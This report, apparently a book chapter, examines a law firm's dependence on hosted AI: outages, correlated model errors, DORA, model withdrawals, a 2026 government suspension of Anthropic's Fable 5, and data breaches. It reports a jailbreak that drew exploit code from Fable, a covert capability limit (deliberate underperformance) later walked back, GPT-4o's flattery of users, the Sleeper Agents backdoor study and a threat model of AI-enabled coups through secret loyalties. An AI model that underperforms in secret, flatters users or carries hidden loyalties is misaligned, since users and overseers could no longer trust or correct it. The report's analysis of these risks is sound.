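Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, argues that a backup needs to run on different infrastructure, and that users need to have tried it and be able to switch to it without rewriting code. The law firm could check all this by blocking its main assistant on a quiet morning and asking ten lawyers to review a contract with the backup. It may find that half of them have no password, or that its standard clauses exist only in the main assistant. The firm also needs to know beforehand whether its clients allow the backup's vendor to receive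 their documents. The same exercise would prepare the firm for a developer deliberately withdrawing a model.

A test with ten lawyers cannot show what would happen during a real outage, when thousands of other customers may switch to the same backup. The live backups described in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* help only if the other providers have spare capacity. The firm should check whether its contract reserves any.

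Notebookcheck recommends running a model on the user's own hardware as a more dependable fallback than a second subscription. That makes sense for a fallback, because a fault at Cloudflare or in Memphis would not affect a small model in the firm's office, and the model would only have to be good enough for a few hours.

The case for large clouds is stronger when the comparison is between main systems. If a graphics card in the firm's only AI server fails and takes two days to replace, the firm has 48 hours of downtime, more than a provider with 99.5% availability has in a year. Hyperscalers keep spare machines and have engineers on duty all night. The firm's one advantage is that it can schedule maintenance for a Sunday, while cloud providers serve customers in every time zone, so their maintenance always falls in somebody's working day.

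There is little public data to settle the comparison. Cloud companies publish incident histories, but a law firm that runs its own server has no reason to report its outages. A fair test would follow similar firms with the same workload, some using hosted models and some using their own servers, and count the working hours each lost to outages.

Even if hosted models did better on that test, a regulator might still worry about simultaneous failures. If 1,000 firms that each lose 40 hours a year to outages at different times all move to one cloud that fails for 10 hours a year, each firm loses 30 fewer hours. But all 1,000 now stop at once, perhaps on the day of a court deadline.

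### The same mistake from different models

Models can also make the same mistake while every status page shows normal service. If two assistants overlook the same dangerous clause, the second gives the firm false confidence.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the 71-model leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

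Buying models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 points more on the larger. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so a buyer who picks the two best models has less chance of one catching the other's mistakes.

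The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models may choose the same one. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also be marked wrong together for giving the right answer, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked interviewees at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, because the employers all used the same job description and some applicants would have been unsuitable for any of them. The rest could mean that applying to another employer no longer gives a rejected applicant a fresh chance.

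Research from 2026 supports this, with some important qualifications. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest to the law firm's situation. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user cannot know which one to believe. Weaker models can also outvote a strong one, so shared errors are not the only reason the vote did badly.

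*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The human comparison is rough because the earlier research used different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

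By a standard formula, n sources with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged other systems' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the shared errors were ignored. By the same formula, the three forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

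In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali rotated the options and removed the effect of guessing, very little was left. Some apparent agreement between models on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from the format. Letter preference cannot explain the forecasting result, though, because those models gave probabilities instead of choosing letters.

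The law firm can test both assistants before it buys, without resolving this debate. It could take 200 clauses from old contracts whose problems its lawyers already know, and give them to both assistants as ordinary text. If each assistant misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should both miss only about two of the same clauses. If they both miss 12 of the same clauses, the second assistant is still useful when the first has an outage, but the firm should not treat agreement between them as a second opinion.

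### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some technology companies whose failure could stop many banks at once. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and investment firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts, report major incidents, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. DORA doesn't cover the law firm, but the firm's list of dependencies is a small version of the same register.

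Three European supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider what a supplier's failure would do to the financial system, how many important institutions depend on it and how easily those institutions could replace it. The authorities can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. They cannot force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can order banks to stop using it as a last resort.

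DORA's definition of technology services is broad enough to include a model that a bank reaches over the internet, so a bank's contract with OpenAI belongs in its register. But the authorities directly supervise only the suppliers they list as critical. The first list, published on 18 November 2025, had 19 companies on it, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So a bank buying an OpenAI model had a supervised supplier if it bought through Microsoft's cloud, but not if it bought directly from OpenAI. Cloudflare, whose network failed on the day the list came out, was not on it either.

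The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators from the major economies but cannot make binding rules. In 2023 it published a toolkit to help authorities identify suppliers on which the whole financial system depends. In its 2024 report on AI, it listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main vulnerabilities, along with the danger that institutions using similar models will make similar decisions. DORA has no test for similar decisions. A bank could register every contract and switch easily between two model developers, and still approve the same bad loans with either one.

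## Checking who can withdraw or change a model

A second model from another developer helps the law firm during an outage, and also if a company withdraws the first model or changes it until it no longer suits the firm. Outage records are of little use in judging the risk of withdrawal or change, which depends on decisions by companies and governments. The firm has to find out who can make those decisions, how much notice it would get and where it could appeal.

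| Power over the assistant | Who may hold it | What the firm should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | App vendor, model developer, cloud company | A minimum notice period before a model retires |
| Change its behaviour | App vendor, model developer | Dated versions that stay fixed, and a log of changes |
| Refuse a customer | App vendor, model developer, cloud company | Banned uses, excluded countries and owners, and a route of appeal |
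| Order any of this | A government with authority over one of the companies | Refunds, and a right to leave if an order stops the service |

A contract between the firm and its vendor does not bind a government, so the firm can only settle in advance who bears the cost if a government orders the model withdrawn or changed.

### Retirements and refusals

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many people had built working habits around GPT-4o, and some felt attached to its warm manner. They protested, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

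Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it throughout August 2025. Business software often gets better protection than a chatbot subscription. For example, Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The law firm should check which kind of access its app vendor has. It should not count on a protest, which worked for GPT-4o because so many people joined in.

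Developers also refuse particular customers. In June 2025, when the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, saying its staff had broken a rule against using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. A law firm that doesn't compete with Anthropic could still lose access to Claude if its app vendor does, or if a competitor buys the vendor.

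### Changes that users cannot see

A chatbot's operator usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the user types. By editing this prompt, an employee can change the chatbot's answers within minutes, without retraining the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It published the prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a code update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. In both cases, outsiders could see that the answers had changed but had to rely on xAI's account of the cause.

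Users may not notice subtler changes to a model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, one paragraph in its long safety disclosures said the model would answer requests for help with advanced AI development less well than it could, without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and within about a day it apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.

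The law firm can look for changes by giving its assistant the same 200 test clauses every month. If the assistant normally misses 20, missing 24 could be chance, but missing 40 almost certainly wouldn't be. The test is unlikely to catch rare or targeted changes. If a developer weakened 0.03% of answers at random, there would be only a 6% chance that any of the 200 were affected. Fable's restriction applied to AI development, so contract clauses would never have triggered it. Customers depend on the developer to disclose changes like that and on someone to read the disclosure, which in Fable's case was in a 319-page document.

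A developer can limit changes to a model by keeping a dated version available with fixed weights, but it can still change the filters around the model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

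The two sides disagree about what followed. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a narrow flaw that revealed minor, already known vulnerabilities, and complains that the government offered only verbal evidence.

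At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports that the model answered at 9:57 pm and was unavailable at 9:59, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers saw an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

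In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the letter probably relied on export rules, which count giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without public consultation, as it had already done for advanced chips. Nobody had used these rules to control access to an AI model before.

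It is doubtful that the export rules extend that far. They would apply most naturally to a model's weights, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions whether the export rules fit. The government did not publish the letter, so outside lawyers had to work from Anthropic's description of it.

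### What customers lost, and how they coped

Fable stayed off for more than 430 hours, until 1 July. That is about ten times the yearly downtime of a provider with 99.5% availability, although Anthropic's other models kept working. The damage is hard to measure. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports a British member of parliament saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The consultancy Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), judged that the immediate effect was limited, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Few companies can have rebuilt an important process around it in that time. The same order would have been much more disruptive if the model had been in use for a year.

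Most customers could fall back on an older Claude model or a competitor. Gartner advised them to choose the substitute for each task themselves, and to pause any work for which a weaker model would not be good enough. Some tasks might have to go back to people. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had just upgraded, if they cancelled by 20 June (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Gartner also warned that most business contracts did not provide for a suspension by a government.

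Access varied among security specialists. Parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports. But some of the roughly 200 organisations that had been testing an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

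The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported jailbreak and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to subscribers on different terms. Anthropic had originally included it in paid plans until 22 June, according to The Free Press Journal. When it returned, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it.

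Customers had no say in any of this, and the rules for the next case remain unclear. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for such models in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this informal system is worse than formal licensing because companies can hardly contest it.

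Anthropic itself wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. That seems a reasonable standard for a regulator. An order to block a model should come with published reasons, a deadline for review and a way for customers to be heard, even if in an emergency they have to wait until the model is switched off.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

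The export order was the American government's second action against Anthropic in 2026. The first came from the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had been using Claude since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

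The department used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The judge also noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

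The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The two rulings concern different statutes and can both stand, which leaves Anthropic with one lawful and one unlawful designation from the same dispute.

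The supply chain risk designation is narrower than a ban. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government's argument also matters to civilian buyers. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A supplier that trains and updates a model could alter it to refuse an order at a critical moment, and the customer might not find out until then.

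This is the critics' claim about control, made by one of the world's most powerful customers. The argument is sound for hosted models in general, but it is weak as a case against Anthropic because it applies to any supplier that can change a model after delivery. Agreeing to every lawful use would not remove OpenAI's or Google's ability to do so. A buyer with this worry should ask who installs updates, whether it can test them first and whether it can keep running the old version. A law firm with 200 people usually can't demand its own copy on its own network, as an army can.

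### Could a few insiders seize power?

The most serious worry about control is that people inside a company or government who have the best models before anyone else could use them to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They first observe that nobody can take or hold a country alone. A coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

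The argument is that if AI systems become able to do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader will need fewer people who might refuse orders. Whoever controls the training of the systems can decide whom they obey. A head of state could openly demand systems loyal to the office or to the person in it. A few developers could also build in a secret loyalty, and the systems might pass it on if they later helped to design their successors.

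Exclusive access makes this worse. A company whose models automate its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else. A handful of people there could then use huge numbers of copies of the models for strategy, weapons design and cyberattacks, without involving human staff. They might do this for themselves or with a politician or a general.

The argument depends on machines that armies do not yet have. People still guard buildings, drive most vehicles and arrest ministers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about more capable future systems, and they want safeguards in place before those systems are deployed. There is no track record from which to estimate the odds.

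Another objection is that rivals would keep up. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which seems too small a gap to give anyone a monopoly on power. But that comparison covers only released models and leaves out those that developers keep for themselves. Four months might also be a long time if AI research were moving much faster than it does now.

Secret loyalties may be hard to build reliably, but a simple kind of hidden behaviour is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The result makes the danger credible, but a rule triggered by a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could train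 a model to have such loyalty.

In 2026 the American government switched off Anthropic's best models in one evening, which also suggests that AI companies are not all-powerful. A government could use this power to stop a rogue executive, but a rogue head of state could also use it against a company that refused to cooperate. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier might influence military systems is close to the paper's fear of secret loyalties, and Anthropic's two exceptions are a little like a soldier's refusal to obey an order.

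The argument is useful to regulators because inspectors can check whether any one person can change a model's training or instructions alone, who can use the strongest internal model without its safeguards, and whether anyone independent reads the logs. xAI said that one unauthorised change got past its review in May 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the most powerful capabilities. They do not recommend giving everybody access, because that would arm other people too.

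### The case for being able to recall a model

A company that can withdraw a model can also repair it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. It began to reverse the update three days later, and users didn't have to install anything. Anthropic's new filter also reached every Fable customer at once. The filter stops the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). However, it blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and customers cannot decline it.

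A recall makes the world safer only if people can't get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. Anthropic tested eight other models on the exploit from Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the tests are right, withdrawing Fable for 18 days did very little to limit attackers. The recall did give Anthropic time to build the filter, and it would have been far more useful if the flaw had exposed something that only Fable could do.

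With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Governments can't shut off access after publication as they did on 12 June, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they still have some influence at a few chokepoints.

### What a downloaded copy changes

If the law firm had been running an open-weight model on its own server that evening, a letter to the developer would not have stopped the model. The developer also could not have changed it secretly. Every morning, the firm could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, and compare it with the one it recorded on the day of the download. If even one number in the file had changed, the hashes would not match.

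That check works only on the firm's own machine. If the firm pays an inference provider to run the same open model, the provider can add a system prompt, switch to a compressed version or close the account. The firm can move to another provider more easily than it could replace a closed model, but the new provider could do the same things.

The copy also goes out of date, because its training doesn't cover later changes in the law. The developer may decide not to publish the next version, or may publish it under a stricter licence. Someone at the firm has to find out about flaws and install the corrections.

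Countries face the same choice on a larger scale. After the June order, European politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan reports that the EU relies on non-EU suppliers for about 70% of its cloud computing, and that the United States and China together control around 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If a European hospital runs an open model in an American company's cloud, the model's developer can no longer cut it off, but the cloud company and the American government still can. European businesses have nevertheless resisted pressure to buy local AI because they expect it to be less efficient, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

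The law firm's problem is smaller, and a fallback model on a server in its own office would solve most of it.

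## Estimating the chance and size of a data breach at one large provider

Moving the takeover contract from the provider to a server in the law firm's office would not make it safe, because thieves can break into that server too. To compare the two, the firm has to estimate how likely a breach is at each and how much data thieves would take.

The firm can start by listing what the provider stores and for how long. If each of the firm's 200 people sends ten prompts every working day, two years of undeleted conversation history contains about a million prompts. A model trained on these prompts may also reveal parts of them.

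The next list is of everyone who can reach each store: the provider's engineers, staff who review flagged material, suppliers with readable copies, and anyone who steals a lawyer's password. The firm then needs the chance of a breach in a year and the share of the store that one breach would reach. The average yearly loss is

people in the store × yearly chance of a breach × share of the store that a breach reaches.

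### One store or a thousand

Suppose 100 million people use AI, and each store of conversations has a 1% chance of a breach each year. Suppose also that a breach exposes everything in the store, and that breaches at different stores are independent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how keeping the same data in one place changes the risk.

| | One store of 100 million users | 1,000 stores of 100,000 users |
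|---|---|---|
| Average number of users hit per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 99.996% |
| Result in most years | Nobody hit | 700,000 to 1.3 million users hit |
| Chance of more than 3 million users hit in a year | 1% | Less than one in ten million |

A user's own risk is 1% a year in both columns, so a user who cares only about their own records has no reason to prefer either design. A regulator might prefer the separate stores, because one breach of the single store can expose 100 million people's conversations. Someone who judged the designs by ten years of news would probably prefer the single store, because it has a 90% chance of going that long without a breach, while the separate stores would have about 100 breaches between them.

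The harm from a breach may not grow in proportion to the number of people affected. A thief who had every conversation could search those of thousands of law firms for the word "takeover" at once, which is worth more than the same search at one firm. But a blackmailer can contact only a limited number of people, so the hundred-millionth stolen record may do less harm than the first.

If separate stores run the same software, a single flaw could also open all of them. If such flaws made up a tenth of each small store's risk, everyone's data would be lost together about once in 1,000 years, compared with once in 100 years for the single store.

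Assuming that a breach takes everything probably overstates the loss at a large provider, which can divide its data among many systems with different keys. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that attackers who broke into the inference provider Fireworks AI reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at its customer Notion. If a breach of the single store reached 1% of its users, the average number of people affected would fall from a million a year to 10,000.

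### Attackers and defenders

The chance of a breach probably differs between the two designs. A larger store is worth more effort to a thief, but its owner can also afford more protection. Staffing one security desk around the clock takes about five people. At $100,000 a year each, the desk costs $5 per user per year for a store with 100,000 users, and half a cent for a store with 100 million.

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on security. In their model, v is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing extra, L is the loss from a breach, and S(z) is the chance that remains after the company spends an extra z. Its expected net gain is (v − S(z))L − z, so it should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never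 more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. Later researchers constructed other functions for which the best amount exceeds this limit.

One simple version of the model is S(z) = v / (1 + az), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The company's best level of spending satisfies 1 + az = √(avL), which leaves a breach chance of √(v / (aL)). A store with 1,000 times the potential loss should therefore be about 32 times less likely to be breached.

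To apply this to the two designs, suppose a breach costs $10 per user, an unprotected store has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and *a* is 0.001 per dollar.

| Design | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance | Average users hit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate stores | $9,000 each, $9 million in total | 1% each | 1 million |
| One store, same conditions | $315,000 | 0.03% | 32,000 |
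| One store, certain to be breached if unprotected | $1 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| The same, and a dollar buys a hundredth as much protection | $9.9 million | 1% | 1 million |

In this model, extra attackers cancel the large store's advantage only if protection is also about 100 times harder to buy. That is possible, because a large provider has thousands of employees, laptops and programs, and a thief may need only one weak one. In May 2026, attackers poisoned TanStack, an open-source software library, and infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI had begun to install settings that would have blocked the download, but had not yet installed them on those two devices, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data.

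The model also includes only the company's loss. If society's loss from a breach is ten times the provider's, the provider will spend too little on security and leave the chance of a breach about three times as high as it should be. Fines and liability can narrow that gap, but they work less well on a small company, which can go bankrupt before it pays.

Real breach rates by size of organisation are hard to interpret. In the British government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, rising to 67% of those with 50 to 249 employees, such as the law firm, and 74% of larger ones. But the survey includes failed attacks, and most of the businesses that reported anything had received phishing, fraudulent messages meant to trick staff. A large company has more people to receive such messages and more specialists to notice them,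 so these rates don't establish that data is safer in many small stores.

Email allows a more direct comparison between separate servers and a hosted service. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that many organisations ran on their own servers, and broke into tens of thousands of those servers. The flaws did not affect Microsoft's hosted email. In 2023, intruders with a stolen Microsoft signing key read hosted mailboxes at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. An American government review board judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The attack on separate servers had far more victims, but the intruders in the hosted service could choose whose email to read, and they chose senior officials.

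Small AI companies are not obviously safer than large ones either. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that thieves stole prompts from three inference providers. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the reseller 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs exposed.

### Incidents at developers and their suppliers

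Nobody publishes a yearly breach rate for large AI developers, so an estimate has to start from the incidents that became public.

| Date | What outsiders could reach | Did anyone take or read it? | Users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Other ChatGPT users' chat titles and some payment details | Yes, users saw titles | Titles, perhaps some first messages |
| By April 2023 | OpenAI's internal messaging | Yes | None reported |
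| January 2025 | DeepSeek's log database | Only the researchers, as far as is known | Yes |
| November 2025 | Contact details of OpenAI users, held by Mixpanel | Yes | No |
| October 2026 | The ChatGPT account of anyone who opened a malicious link | Only in researchers' tests, as far as is known | Yes |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems | Yes, researchers with permission to test | No, according to Anthropic |

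Criminals or intruders clearly took data in two of these cases, but neither is known to have involved users' conversations. Two other cases exposed whole conversations, but there is no public evidence of theft.

The March 2023 bug depended most directly on pooling. ChatGPT's servers fetched user data through shared connections. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the requested data could stay in the connection and go to the next user. OpenAI found that the bug might have exposed payment details for 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, but no full card numbers. On the law firm's own server, the same bug could only have shown one colleague's data to another.

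DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, made a more basic mistake by leaving a database open to anyone on the internet without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it within minutes. The database held more than a million log entries, including chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. This was an exposure, and a million log entries could come from far fewer than a million people.

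*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains the ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026, which took much more ingenuity to exploit. ChatGPT can display a web page inside a conversation, in a sealed frame that cannot read the signed-in page around it. But when a conversation also contained a graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library into the signed-in page, and the library accepted messages from any sender. An attacker could put a graph and a web page into one conversation and publish it with the normal sharing link. The web page then sent the library a message with hidden content, which the library displayed in the signed-in page. ChatGPT blocked scripts from unknown sites but allowed them from YouTube, and one YouTube address returned code that the attacker had written into the request.

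Once the victim opened the link, the code could list their conversations, read a private one and send it to an outside server. Goyal's team, at the security company Parameter, reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI confirmed it three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid a $5,000 reward, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The team had tested the flaw only on its own accounts, so we can't tell from the tests whether anyone else had found it.

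An attacker using this flaw would have had to get each user to open a link. Strict limits on what OpenAI's staff could access would not have protected users, because the code used the victim's own access. The attacker could have taken less data from a user who had deleted old conversations.

Other intruders stole data from suppliers such as Mixpanel, which measured how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. The breach began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025), and the attacker exported names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel noticed the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the dataset on 25 November. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day but did not add until December that the data covered some ChatGPT users as well as API customers (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security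 incident*, OpenAI, 2025). A thief with this list could write the law firm a convincing email in OpenAI's name. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers, so companies that store conversations separately might still share a supplier like this one.

In spring 2026, attackers used a poisoned copy of the open-source library LiteLLM to break into Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The known victims were mostly people who had worked for Mercor, not chatbot users. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that one class action covers more than 40,000 people. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive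 Worker Information* (2026) reports that the exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

A library containing malicious code also ran in the process OpenAI uses to certify its Mac apps. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026). With a stolen certificate, a criminal could have passed off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine and collected prompts without accessing OpenAI's servers.

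The Anthropic case was a test under the company's programme for outside security researchers. AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got in through third-party business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral never reached customer conversations or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the systems that matter most to users may be much better defended than the ones around them. But Anthropic benefits from that interpretation, and the two sides disagree about how serious the intrusion was.

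### Chats that users made public

In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of personal ChatGPT conversations through Google, although nobody had broken into anything. Users had created public links to the chats, usually to share them with someone they knew. The dialog box offered an option to make the chat discoverable, which is off by default in a screenshot Willison reproduces. According to heise online's *Private chats can be found on Google*, many people who switched it on apparently did not understand that search engines would list the chat.

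Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just pulled a controversial ChatGPT feature* reports an early count of more than 4,500 such chats. eMarketer, citing the news site 404 Media, puts the figure at around 100,000. OpenAI removed the option because it made accidental sharing too easy, and asked search engines to drop the pages. Deleting a link did not immediately remove the search engines' copies.

This was a design failure. The software worked as OpenAI had intended, so better database security would not have prevented it. A provider could have caught the problem by showing the dialog to 100 people and asking them who could read the chat. If five answered wrongly and a million users ticked the box, about 50,000 would publish a chat by mistake. A small provider with the same dialog would have the same error rate, but fewer people would publish a chat by mistake.

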